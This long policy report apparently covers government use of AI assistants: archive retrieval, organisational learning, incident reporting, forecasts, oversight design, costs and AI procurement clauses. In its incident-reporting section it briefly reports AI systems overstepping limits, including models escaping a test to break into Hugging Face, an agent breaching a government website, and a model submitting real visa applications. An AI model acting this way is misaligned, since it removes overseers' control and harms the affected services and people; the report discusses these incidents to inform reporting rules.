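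The Australian rule that staff should mark unchecked AI-written documents would help here, because a retrieval system could also use the mark to rank these documents below their sources or leave them out. It makes more sense to leave out documents that nobody has checked against their sources than to leave out everything AI helped to write, which will soon include a large share of government documents. The system could also group passages by origin, so that the officer sees one evaluation and two copies of its figure instead of three sources. Nobody appears to have measured how much unchecked AI writing government archives already contain.

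### If the supplier withdraws the model

A ministry may need its archive for decades, far longer than suppliers normally offer a model. If a supplier withdraws the language model that writes the answers, the ministry can connect another to the same index, although some answers will change. Replacing the embedding model, which converts documents into numbers for searching, takes more work. The numbers from one embedding model generally can't be used with another, so the ministry would have to process every document again before the search worked.

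The European Parliament's AI tools depend heavily on American models, according to The Next Web's *The European Parliament is building its own AI*, and the Parliament's press service says the choice of models is under review. Open-source models would reduce the risk of losing access to a model, because a supplier cannot withdraw a copy that a ministry runs itself. Whatever its contract says about notice of withdrawal, a ministry should keep the documents, expiry dates and links in a standard format outside the supplier's product. It should also keep a set of questions with known answers, so staff can test a replacement before they rely on it.

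### What governments have deployed

The European Parliament's Archibot, one of the best-known archive assistants in government, runs on Claude and lets researchers, policymakers and the public ask questions about more than 2.1 million official documents. Anthropic's *European Parliament expands access to their archives with Claude* reports an 80% reduction in the time people spend on searching and analysis. That figure comes from the company that makes the model, and it doesn't measure whether the answers were correct or complete. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *How not to deploy generative AI* criticises the Parliament's archivists for accepting Anthropic's claims about how it trains Claude, which no independent evaluation had confirmed.

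Luxembourg's national library offers a similar chatbot, and the US National Archives has piloted one. These tools mainly help people explore historical collections, which is easier than telling a minister which of two evaluations is current.

Few tests of archive assistants have a published accuracy figure. One is the test of a chatbot for Greek government decisions, which answered about two thirds of its questions correctly but used a model that is now out of date. No published trial appears to show that officials with an archive assistant repeat fewer old mistakes. A ministry could start with a smaller test by choosing 50 past findings that somebody later corrected, asking the assistant about each in the words of the original document, and counting how often it gives the corrected answer.

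### Whether easy answers weaken expertise

An officer who reads ten old evaluations to answer one question also learns how evaluators measure take-up, which regions are unusual and whose work to trust, none of which they would learn by getting the answer in ten seconds. That background knowledge would make someone suspicious of a 12% fall, and in the mammogram test very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners did. A ministry that relies on an assistant for ten years could therefore end up with few people able to notice the assistant's errors. It might also worry less about losing experienced staff, because their files would still be searchable.

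Victoria's smart-meter programme shows the danger of depending on others for expertise. The government relied on private companies' judgement from the start, and a manager from a consumer group told Corbett and colleagues that the industry has all the expertise in energy policy.

But an assistant should be compared with what officials do now, and many of them do not read old evaluations. One senior official, who had joined the Treasury 20 years earlier, told Allott that it had a library then that nobody used. In Tasmania, officials working on the family violence plan did not look at a checklist they had from an earlier bushfire task force, though it would have helped. An assistant might give such officials their first contact with their department's past. A ministry could test which effect is stronger by giving the assistant to half of its new policy officers for six months, then asking all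 of them to find planted faults in a briefing without it. Nobody seems to have run such a trial.

### When memory protects bad habits

Better memory can also make a government more resistant to change. Corbett and colleagues cite earlier research which found that memory can narrow the solutions people consider and entrench those who already hold power. But Pollitt noted that organisations which lose touch with their past also often keep following procedures that no longer work. A former British housing minister told Corbett and colleagues that lobbyists immediately seek out every new minister. Lobbyists who have followed a policy for longer than the minister's officials have can choose which parts of its history the minister hears.

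One Tasmanian official warned against rejecting an idea because it failed ten years ago. An archive assistant could make such rejections easier, since it can find a past failure for almost any proposal. Its answers would be more useful if they included the reasons for the failure, so that officials could check whether those reasons still apply. If an earlier heating reform failed because households had to apply by post, its failure is a weak argument against a reform that lets them apply online.

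An archive also contains mostly what officials and organised groups wrote. Tenants who never heard about a consultation left no documents in it, so an assistant that summarises "the main concerns" will leave them out again. The number of documents supporting a position does not show that it was right. If officials had used an assistant to search the Robodebt files in 2017, it would probably have found many documents that applied income averaging and very few that questioned it, including the 2014 legal advice, which was correct.

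## How do public bodies learn from their errors?

A ministry can have access to all its old evaluations and still repeat a mistake, because finding the record of an error does not remove its cause. In *Organizational Learning* (1978), Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguished two ways an organisation can respond to an error. In single-loop learning, it corrects the error but keeps its existing rules and goals. In double-loop learning, it also changes the rule, goal or assumption that produced the error. Argyris compared single-loop learning to a thermostat, which turns the heat on whenever a room falls below a set temperature. Double-loop learning would include asking whether that temperature is right.

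Suppose the heating ministry learns that take-up in the trial fell by 18%, not 12%. Correcting the figure in the briefing is single-loop learning. Double-loop learning would require staff to ask why an officer could give a minister an unchecked figure, or whether a trial in one region should ever support a national rule. Deloitte's faulty report for the Australian government led to both kinds of change. The firm corrected its references, and the finance department changed its contract rules on AI.

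Most errors, such as a mistyped date, need only a correction, and a department doesn't have time to reconsider its eligibility rules over each one. Recurring errors need more than that. In Robodebt, a successful appeal cancelled one debt but left income averaging in place. Argyris thought organisations seldom question their rules because doing so embarrasses the people who made them. In his view, colleagues avoid the subject and don't acknowledge that they are avoiding it. He based this on years of working with organisations, not on a measurement of how often it happens, but many officials would probably recognise it.

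### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

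The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, then set up a scheme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so since 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, has collected the reports. Analysts read them, remove identifying details, and send alerts to the people who can fix a hazard. In return, the FAA generally does not fine pilots or suspend their licences for an unintentional violation that they reported within ten days. NASA has received more than two million reports. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports can show that a hazard exists but not how common it is.

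A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. Under international rules, the only purpose of such an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. The board cannot force anyone to adopt its recommendations, but the transport secretary must respond within 90 days to those addressed to the department. The board publishes whether it finds each response acceptable. Flying has become far safer since the 1970s, but better aircraft, navigation and training contributed too, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from reporting and investigation.

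### NASA's own lessons

NASA has been much less successful at collecting lessons from its own errors. It has had an online database, the Lessons Learned Information System, since 1994, and required managers to share lessons from past projects. In a survey by GAO, the congressional auditor, only 23% of managers had ever entered anything, according to Government Executive's *NASA managers not sharing lessons learned, report says* (2002). Managers said they were too busy and that the database was hard to search and had few useful lessons. Some were also reluctant to discuss mistakes. NASA accepted GAO's recommendations and improved the search.

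Ten years later, little had changed. For its *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012), the NASA Office of Inspector General surveyed the managers of 28 recent science and space-flight projects. Sixteen had used the database and 12 had contributed to it. Until 2007, NASA required managers to submit lessons throughout a project. It then let them wait until the end, when people have forgotten details or moved on. In 2009 the chief engineer and another senior official wrote to NASA's leaders, urging them to collect lessons while memories were fresh, but the chief engineer said the letter had made no measurable difference.

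Lack of money does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Over three years, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory received $70,000 for this work and contributed 35 lessons, while the Glenn Research Center received about $470,000 and contributed five. Some of Glenn's money, however, paid for activities across the agency. The inspector general questioned whether the system was worth its annual cost of about $750,000. The chief engineer still considered it worthwhile and promised to appoint a chief knowledge officer.

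Six of NASA's ten centres did not link lessons to their engineering or management standards. This may have mattered more than the poor search, because engineers have to follow standards, so a lesson that changes one reaches even people who would never have looked for it in the database.

Since NASA runs both systems, their design probably explains the difference between them. A pilot who files a report gets legal protection, and an analyst can turn the report into a warning. A project manager who wrote up a lesson spent time on an entry that perhaps nobody would read.

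### Inquiries that end when they report

Public inquiries can investigate more deeply than either system. Many can compel witnesses to testify, and they can question a policy's purpose as well as how officials carried it out. But a British inquiry normally closes once it delivers its report, and nobody is then automatically responsible for checking what the government does with the recommendations. In 2017 the Institute for Government found that parliamentary committees had fully followed up only six of the 68 inquiries held since 1990.

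Coroners' recommendations can go unimplemented in the same way. After a fire killed six people at Lakanal House, a London tower block, in 2009, the coroner recommended that the government review its guidance on fire safety in buildings. The government had not finished the review when the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. The Grenfell inquiry recommended that the government keep a public record of recommendations from inquiries, coroners and parliamentary committees, showing what it had done about each one or why it had refused. The government accepted this recommendation in 2025.

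Such a record would give inquiries something like the follow-up that aviation investigators already have. It would be most useful if it separated the recommendations the government has accepted from those it has carried out, since a minister can accept a recommendation "in principle" and change nothing. The government can also properly refuse a recommendation if it gives its reasons, because inquiries do not have to pay for what they recommend.

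### What GAO found about AI purchases

Under White House guidance from April 2025, US agencies are supposed to use an online repository to share what they learn from buying AI. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of government, developed the repository. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases at GSA and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs. None of the four agencies systematically collected lessons to put in the repository. Officials said this was because their agencies' policies did not require it, and GAO read the policies and confirmed that they did not.

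The Department of Veterans Affairs tried a tool that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts. It dropped the tool in January 2023 because the improvement over existing methods did not justify the extra cost. Officials did not record any lessons, although the department has several other AI purchases related to suicide prevention.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of Homeland Security, used a model to assess disaster damage from aerial images. Staff found that it was poor at distinguishing types of dwelling, and expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the supplier but did not document the problem, and FEMA later extended its use of the supplier for another year. Until Homeland Security retired the tool, FEMA staff elsewhere in the country could have relied on it without knowing about either weakness.

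Some teams learned from their own mistakes. Staff on Maven, a Defense Department system that finds potential targets in images, realised that their early contracts were too vague to hold suppliers to weekly deliveries, and they are adding performance requirements to later ones. But officials at all the agencies told GAO that they had to work out for themselves how to buy AI.

GAO recommended that each of the four agencies require its officials to collect lessons and submit them to the repository. All four agreed. In letters published with the report, Homeland Security set a target date of 31 July 2026 and Veterans Affairs set one of 1 August, while the other two gave no date. In mid-July, before either target date, GAO still listed all four recommendations as open. The Defense Department has been slow with related work. A 2022 strategy called for a toolkit with standard contract clauses and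 ways to evaluate AI systems, and GAO reports that the toolkit was still under development in September 2025.

The 13 purchases were not a representative sample, and GAO did not measure whether the missing lessons led to worse purchases. GAO's remedy resembles what NASA already had, a database and an instruction to use it. The new requirement is probably necessary, since the agencies collected little without one, but NASA's experience suggests it will not be enough. Agencies could also require buyers to search the repository before signing a contract, and turn the best-supported lessons into standard clauses.

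A standard contract clause reaches buyers who never open the repository. GSA adopted one for AI contracts that took effect on 19 October 2026. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), suppliers must tell the government within seven days about any material change that makes a system's outputs more biased, weakens its safeguards or worsens its performance. The clause does not require anyone to record what they learned from the change.

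### What AI incident schemes require

Most duties to report AI incidents apply to the companies that build the most powerful models, as Fischer and Presta explain in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026). Public bodies that use those models have fewer obligations.

| Scheme | What companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
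| New York and Illinois, from the start of 2027 | Essentially the same incidents | 72 hours |
| European Union | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay |
| White House task force, since October 2026 | Incidents involving their models | Immediately |

The legal definitions of a reportable AI incident are narrow. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI reported it to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Commentators disagree about whether EU law required a report. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it did, but that the rule may not cover similar incidents in future. Fischer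 and Presta think the definition arguably did not cover the July incident.

The White House made its demand after an Anthropic model accidentally submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website. The model was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form but found the real one there. According to Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026), the task force said that disclosure was now a national security obligation, but its statement did not specify any penalties. The task force then asked a senior defence official to design the reporting process, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026).

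Australia is also moving towards compulsory reporting. After an OpenAI agent breached a government health statistics website, the company waited a month before reporting it by email to a general public inbox. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet used the case to examine how prepared the government was for AI risks in general, in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. The government accepted all 18 recommendations, which ask officials to consider reporting deadlines but do not create a duty to report, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised mandatory reporting and a new regulator, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

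None of these company schemes is designed to catch a false figure in a ministry's briefing. Australian government agencies, however, must have a way to manage AI incidents under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025). The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A* defines an incident to include the use of an AI system as well as its malfunction, so the definition could cover an official's misplaced trust in a summary. But it is based on an OECD definition that requires actual harm, so there may be no incident to report if the economist catches a false figure the day before the minister reads it.

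Aviation's experience is a good reason to collect near misses too. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends requiring AI developers to report them. It also recommends independent investigation of the serious ones, checks that developers make the fixes they promise, and a trial of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. A ministry could adopt the same measures for its own staff without waiting for a law.

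### Forecasts and review dates

A policy can fail without anyone noticing, unlike a plane crash. If officials write in the heating decision only that the new rules will "improve targeting", almost any result will be consistent with that claim. They can make the decision testable by recording a forecast, a date for checking it and the evidence that would change their minds. For example, they could record a 60% chance that no more than 5,000 claimants who still qualify will drop out in the first year. In the same record, they could assign the head of analysis to count these claimants when the year ends, and commit the ministry to reconsidering the rules if the number is higher. This commitment makes a missed forecast a reason for double-loop learning.

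Officials need to write down their forecast before the result is known, because people who know how something turned out tend to misremember what they expected. It is also better to assign the review to a post than to a named person, who may have left by the time it is due.

With several forecasts, the ministry can calculate a Brier score, named after Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist who proposed it in 1950. Each outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

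Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

Suppose the heating record contains three forecasts for the first year.

| Forecast | Probability | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ministry saves at least £7 million | 80% | Yes | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| No more than 5,000 claimants who still qualify drop out | 60% | No | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| The new application form is ready on time | 90% | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |

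The errors add up to 0.41, so the score is 0.41 ÷ 3, or about 0.14. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Officials can expect the best score when they report the probability they actually believe. An official who believes an event has a 60% chance and reports 60% can expect an average squared error of 0.24. If the same official claims to be certain the event will happen, the error will be 0 when it does and 1 when it does not, for an expected average of 0.40. The ministry can score its AI assistant's forecasts on the same questions, which would show whether officials should give those forecasts any weight.

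Three forecasts are too few to judge anyone. If the ministry had missed its savings target, the score would have been 0.34 instead of 0.14. But larger exercises are feasible. David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them generally accurate and, if anything, too cautious. Those forecasts mostly concerned events abroad. Officials have more influence over the results of their own policies, and could choose easy targets or change how they count the results.

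A bad policy can also get a good score. In this example, the only forecast that failed concerned the limit on which the minister's approval depended. The savings forecast came true partly because households lost help that the minister meant them to keep. If each grant is worth £500, excluding 10,000 claimants under the new rules saves £5 million, which is short of the ministry's £7 million target. If 7,200 others who still qualify stop claiming, the ministry saves another £3.6 million and passes the target.

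Whether the savings justify colder homes is a judgement about values, which no score can settle. A score also cannot show what would have happened under the option the minister rejected, such as paying every household slightly less. The ministry could compare the new rules with the old ones by introducing the new rules in half the regions a year early, but this would not test the rejected option.

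### Blame and protection

A policy officer who realises that the 12% figure was wrong has little reason to say so if admitting it could end their career. Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher, compared hospital units in the 1990s and found that the better-led ones recorded more medication errors, apparently because nurses there were more willing to report them. A ministry that praises teams for reporting few errors may therefore be rewarding them for leaving errors unreported.

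But people who lost their grants because of a careless decision may reasonably want somebody to answer for it. On Bovens's definition, accountability requires the possibility of consequences, and a promise of protection removes some of them. To keep this conflict manageable, the FAA excludes accidents, crimes and deliberate violations from its promise. It can still record that a pilot broke a rule even when it imposes no penalty.

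A ministry could make a similar promise to staff who quickly report an honest mistake, but exclude anyone who falsified a record or ignored a warning. The promise would protect the officer, but the ministry would still have to correct the figure, tell the affected households and explain the error to parliament. Some cases would be hard to classify. An officer who did not open the evaluation may have been negligent, or may have had one hour to check 40 claims. The officer's manager should not decide which it was, because the manager may have set the deadline.

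Keeping investigation separate from discipline also helps. By law, the independent investigator for England's health service generally cannot disclose what staff tell it in confidence, so anyone who wants to punish staff usually has to find other evidence. This lets staff speak more freely, but patients and families may never see some of what the investigator learned. A public inquiry usually takes evidence in the open and may criticise people by name, so witnesses have more reason to be guarded.

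A ministry can protect people who report errors and still hold managers responsible for what they do with the reports. If three officers report that nobody on their team has time to open the evaluations, and the manager changes nothing, the team's next false figure is largely the manager's responsibility. To establish that, an auditor would need to know when each report arrived and how the manager responded, but not who sent it.

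## What would a workable design look like, and what would it cost?

For the heating grant, a ministry could combine its checks on evidence, challenge, records and results in one process that takes about 50 hours of staff time. No government appears to have tested such a process as a whole. The design below gives drafting, challenge, approval and audit to different people so that no one has to judge their own work.

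### The heating grant from first question to second-year review

| Stage | Who acts | What the AI does | What staff record | Who can stop or delay it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Minister and policy officer | Nothing | The aim, the options and the limit of 5,000 households | Head of analysis, if the question assumes its answer |
| Evidence | Policy officer, and an analyst who searches separately | Searches files and research, sorts consultation responses | Prompts, answers and sources | Head of analysis |
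| Draft | Policy officer | Drafts the briefing from the saved sources | Each version | The officer's manager |
| Check | Economist who did not draft | Nothing | An entry for each claim that could change the decision | The economist, who can strike out a claim |
| Challenge | Official outside the policy team | A different model writes one critique | Instructions, objections and replies | The challenger, who can return the paper once |
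| Decision | Minister | Nothing | Reasons, forecasts and review dates | The ministry's top official, by asking for a written direction |
| Audit | National audit office | Helps search the logs | Findings | Parliament, once the office reports to it |
| Review after one and two years | Head of analysis | Finds corrections to the evidence | Results against forecasts | The minister, who must reconsider if too many households drop out |

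The minister signs the aim before anyone opens the assistant, so later readers can tell what the ministry wanted before it had any evidence. The economist then checks the 12% claim and limits it to one region and one winter. The challenger has two obvious objections. The plan stays within the minister's limit by only half a percentage point, and nobody has costed paying every household slightly less. If the policy team replies badly, the objections go to the minister in the challenger's own words. This prevents one sceptic from blocking a policy for months and stops the policy team from removing the sceptic's objections.

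In Britain, a department's most senior official, who answers personally to parliament for its spending, must already ask the minister for a written direction before carrying out a plan that looks improper, unworkable or poor value. The minister can insist by issuing one, but the auditors receive a copy.

Suppose the minister approves the plan. A year later, the head of analysis counts 7,200 households that still qualify but have stopped claiming, and finds that the evaluators have corrected the 12% figure to 18%. The decision record already commits the ministry to reconsidering the rules, so nobody has to volunteer to reopen a colleague's policy. The second-year review checks whether the ministry's changes brought those households back.

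Evidence supports some of these stages better than others. The separate search is based on the British trial in which two researchers' lists had only four studies in common. The single critique is based on experiments with AI judges, in which further rounds of debate made no measurable difference. The economist's check responds to failures in which nobody opened the source. Sincere dissenters did better than assigned ones in Nemeth's experiments, so the ministry should pick a challenger who actually doubts the plan, if it can find one. The review dates, the powers to stop the process and the exact division of jobs are matters of judgement.

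### Lighter and stricter versions

Most official papers don't need all this. US agencies already sort AI systems by their stakes. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) requires them to determine early in a purchase whether a system is likely to be high-impact. The definition covers effects on civil rights, safety, and access to things like housing, credit and government services, but only where AI is the main basis for the decision. A ministry could use the same list without that condition, so that briefings count too.

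| Version | When to use it | Before the decision | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | An error would do little harm and be easy to reverse | The author opens the source of any figure that matters, and saves the prompt and answer | A colleague checks 2% of papers, chosen at random |
| Full | An error could do serious or lasting harm | All the stages above | Reviews after one and two years |
| Urgent | The full version would take too long | A second person checks the two most important claims, and a model writes one critique | The decision lapses after 30 days unless the full version confirms it |
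| Secret | Disclosure would do real damage | The full version, by staff with security clearance | Cleared auditors and legislators read the file, and the ministry publishes how many such decisions it made |

An urgent decision gets fewer checks beforehand, so it needs stricter ones afterwards. In a cold spell, the heating minister might have to approve emergency payments overnight. The 30-day limit on that approval gives the minister's team a reason to finish the remaining checks. A time limit doesn't help when an action can't be undone, such as a military raid, so a second official needs the power to refuse it beforehand.

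The person sponsoring a decision should not be the one to label it urgent or secret. The ministry's top official could approve the label and notify the audit office the same day. Secret decisions often have fewer of the ordinary safeguards. For example, OMB's purchasing memorandum does not cover intelligence agencies or national security systems, although other policies do.

### What the checks cost

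The hours below are illustrative assumptions for one full-version decision, based on a briefing with 40 claims, of which six could change the outcome.

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Writing down the aim, options and forecasts | 3 |
| A separate search for evidence | 8 |
| Entries for six important claims, at an hour each | 6 |
| Source notes for 34 other claims, at five minutes each | 3 |
| The challenge and the replies to it | 10 |
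| Extra reading time for the minister and senior officials | 2 |
| Reviews after one and two years | 16 |
| Audit, if auditors spend 60 hours on one decision in 20 | 3 |
| Total | 51 |

Officials in the British Copilot trial reported saving 26 minutes a day. At that rate, a team of four working on the decision for six weeks would save 52 hours, and the checks would take 51. If the true saving were half that, the checks would take 25 hours more than the team saved. Models have improved since that trial, so the saving could also be larger. About 22 of the 51 hours would go to the aim, the forecasts, the reviews and the audit, which would be worth doing even if nobody used AI.

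The checks for the heating grant take 51 hours and cost about £2,550 at £50 an hour, which is little compared with the £3.6 million a year in grants lost by the 7,200 households that wrongly drop out. But a ministry that did the same for 1,000 papers a year would need 51,000 hours, or about 32 full-time staff. If it used the full version for 20 papers and spent half an hour on each of the others, with a two-hour check on one in 50 of those, it would need about 1,550 hours, or roughly one person. If AI saves authors less than half an hour on a routine paper, they may as well write it themselves.

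### Which checks to drop

A ministry can have a good reason for every check and still have a process that hardly anyone can use. Caputo argues that American administrative law reached this state because each era added requirements without removing the old ones. A recent revision of the federal air-quality standard for fine particles took three years to change one number, and the agency had to process 700,000 comments. The rule's preamble, which by law is supposed to be a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose, ran to 200 pages.

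The example does not show how much of the three years was spent on procedure and how much on the science. But Caputo's larger complaint is that a construction company that is ready to sue gets a hearing, while children with asthma do not. Companies file comments partly to prepare a lawsuit, and agencies respond by writing for the judge instead of the public. Companies that have mastered the procedure then resist attempts to simplify it.

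A ministry that adds the checks in this design should therefore remove others, ideally approvals by managers who never open a source. If one such approval takes 15 minutes on each of 1,000 papers, dropping it frees 250 hours, enough for nearly five full-version decisions. Staff could also stop asking the assistant to explain old answers, since it will only generate a new explanation, and stop attaching general notes that "AI helped with this paper". They also need not retest the assistant for every decision. Caputo expects one evaluation of a system to serve many decisions, so that the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the number of decisions.

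Planted errors can show which approvals catch nothing, but this test undervalues checks that guard against rare disasters. A lawyer might find no problem in 99 proposals and then find one like Robodebt, so the ministry should keep legal advice even if it seldom changes anything. The ministry could set an expiry date for other new checks. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum on buying language models, lapses after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

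### What to put in the contract

Much of the design depends on what the supplier has agreed to, and sometimes there is no agreement about AI. GAO describes how the General Services Administration bought maintenance-tracking software that came with a chatbot the agency had not asked for. Without terms written for AI, an agency is more likely to face unexpected costs or a model that becomes less reliable over time.

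The agency's AI clause, in force since October 2026, covers many of the ministry's needs. It applies to chatbots and to office software in which a language model is a material feature. It overrides any conflicting supplier terms, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A supplier that materially breaks the clause must notify the government within 72 hours. The clause is temporary, pending formal rulemaking.

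*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) goes through the clause from a buyer's point of view. For systems that act in several steps, the supplier must provide a summary of the recorded steps and the sources retrieved, through an interface that the agency's own software can use. The clause accurately describes this summary as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". The summary covers only what the system already records, and a supplier that lacks a required function may develop it later. The heating ministry should therefore export one log during a trial and check that it names the three files the assistant retrieved.

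Before replacing a model, the supplier must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days after a major change and 15 after a minor one. The ministry could use that time to put its own test questions to both versions and compare the answers. The supplier's duty to report harmful changes within seven days is weaker protection, because the seven days start when the supplier identifies the change, and by then it may already be affecting briefings.

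Suppliers that resell another company's model can promise less. If the developer retires the model, the reseller only has to pass on the notice within five business days and do its best to provide the successor. Anthropic gave 61 days' notice that it would retire one Claude model on 30 November 2026, and OpenAI scheduled its own testing tools to shut down the same day. A ministry that relied on those tools could lose them just when it needed them, so it should keep its test questions and scoring method in its own files.

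The clause lets the government audit the system by running its own tests on it as staff actually use it. The ministry should name the national audit office in the contract so that auditors can run their own tests without the ministry's permission.

To make suppliers easier to leave, OMB requires agencies to address lock-in when they write contracts and to keep the components needed to run and monitor a system available for as long as necessary. When a contract ends, the clause requires the supplier to delete government data, including search indexes and adapted models, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. Deletion protects confidential files, but it could destroy the evidence behind old decisions if the ministry has not exported its logs first.

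The US rules have gaps too. OMB's memorandum on language models only requires agencies to request an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, user guides and a way to report bad answers. Features that make a model cite its sources are optional, but they should be required for advice to a minister. Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

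American and Australian rules also differ on contractors. Will reports that the US clause generally does not cover AI that a contractor uses internally. It might therefore not have covered Deloitte's use of ChatGPT on its footnotes. OMB lets agencies decide whether to require contractors to disclose such use. Australia's contract templates, updated after the Deloitte report, do cover internal use. A ministry needs terms covering both its own AI assistant and those its consultants use, because either can produce a false figure.

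### Testing a model's values before buying it

A model can get every fact right and still favour some options over others. Frazier and Reddie (2026), in *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, argue that governments should compare a model's reasoning with the public's before buying it. Under their proposal, panels of citizens chosen by lot would receive the facts and competing arguments on a set of hypothetical cases, then give their decisions and reasons. Each model would then answer the same cases, which developers would not see in advance. A model that reached the panels' answer for reasons the panels rejected would score lower than one that matched both the answer and the reasons. Agencies would prefer high-scoring models.

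Frazier and Reddie concede several objections to their method. The public can be wrong, and developers might train models to please the public instead of to reason well. On divisive subjects such as abortion, an average of public opinion may be a view that hardly anyone holds, so the two would test whether a model presents each side fairly. On technical subjects, a panel may follow whoever explained the facts to it. The method also depends on the reasons a model writes down, and those may not be the reasons behind its answer.

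They propose a commission within the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to run the tests, with a limit on how many members can come from one party, staggered six-year terms, and dismissal only for cause. The limit on dismissal might well not survive, because *Trump v. Slaughter* ended such protection for agency heads eleven days before they published.

Governments can also use such tests to impose their own values. A 2025 executive order requires US agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The Department of Energy (2026) has written this requirement into its purchasing policy, and the Pentagon issued guidance in October (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The new contract clause lets the government assess models for "unsolicited ideological content". In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the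 Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said the phrase could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the clause left officials some room to pressure suppliers, though less than earlier drafts had.

A ministry could avoid much of this argument by running a narrower test. It would ask each model the same policy question several times, changing only a detail that ought not to matter, such as the party of the minister who is asking. If the recommendation changes, the model is unsuitable for that work, and people can agree on that without agreeing on the right values. The test would miss a model that has the same political bias whoever asks, so the ministry would still need critics with different political views.

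### When leaders do not want scrutiny

A leader can avoid the process by asking a chatbot on a private phone, giving instructions aloud or declaring an ordinary decision secret. Less visibly, a leader can choose an aim that settles the result and then follow every step. If the heating minister's stated aim is to save £7 million by narrowing eligibility, nobody will have considered whether to make the cut, even if the evidence is accurate and the challenge is honest.

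In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) calls relying on later review in such cases the "oversight fallacy". In his invented example, a city lets an AI system balance costs, environmental targets and performance. The system sends more police to areas with more recorded incidents, the extra police record more incidents, and investment moves towards districts that are already doing well. Officials reviewing individual decisions find nothing wrong, because the system is working as designed. Santoro proposes that legislatures set basic limits on what such systems may do, and require suppliers to show that they meet those limits before they win a contract.

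An elected minister is entitled to put savings first, so an auditor should not be able to veto that aim. But voters and legislators cannot judge the aim unless they know what it is. The ministry should therefore publish it with the options it excluded, and the challenger should be free to question it. A minister who dislikes scrutiny will not do this voluntarily, so it has to be compulsory.

A statute could make a decision invalid unless the record contains the aim, the evidence, the alternatives and the names of those who checked them. Courts can enforce such a law against an unwilling government, as the judge in the teen-pregnancy case did with older rules on giving reasons. But somebody has to sue, and the government may challenge the law itself, as the US Justice Department did with the Presidential Records Act.

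An independent body outside the ministry would hold the logs from the start, before anyone suspects a problem. The supplier would send them there directly each day, so nobody in the ministry could delete the only copy. The body must not depend on the leader it may embarrass. President Trump dismissed the head of the US National Archives in February 2025, and after *Slaughter* Congress has fewer ways to protect such officials. An office that works for the legislature would be safer, although the executive might refuse to send it anything sensitive.

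Stored logs are of little use if nobody can demand to see them. Legislators often have that power, but the majority usually controls it and may belong to the leader's party, as it did when two Democrats asked for Trump's chatbot records. Germany's constitution addresses a similar problem by requiring the federal parliament to set up a committee of inquiry if a quarter of its members ask for one. Legislatures could apply the same threshold to requests for the logs of an AI-assisted decision.

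These protections work best together, with a statute that requires the deposit, an outside body that holds it and a minority of legislators who can open it. None of them captures a conversation on a private phone. For a decision such as the heating cut, the statute could require courts to disregard any unrecorded reason, which would give the minister a strong incentive to use the official system. That would not help with a military raid, which would be over before a court heard the case.
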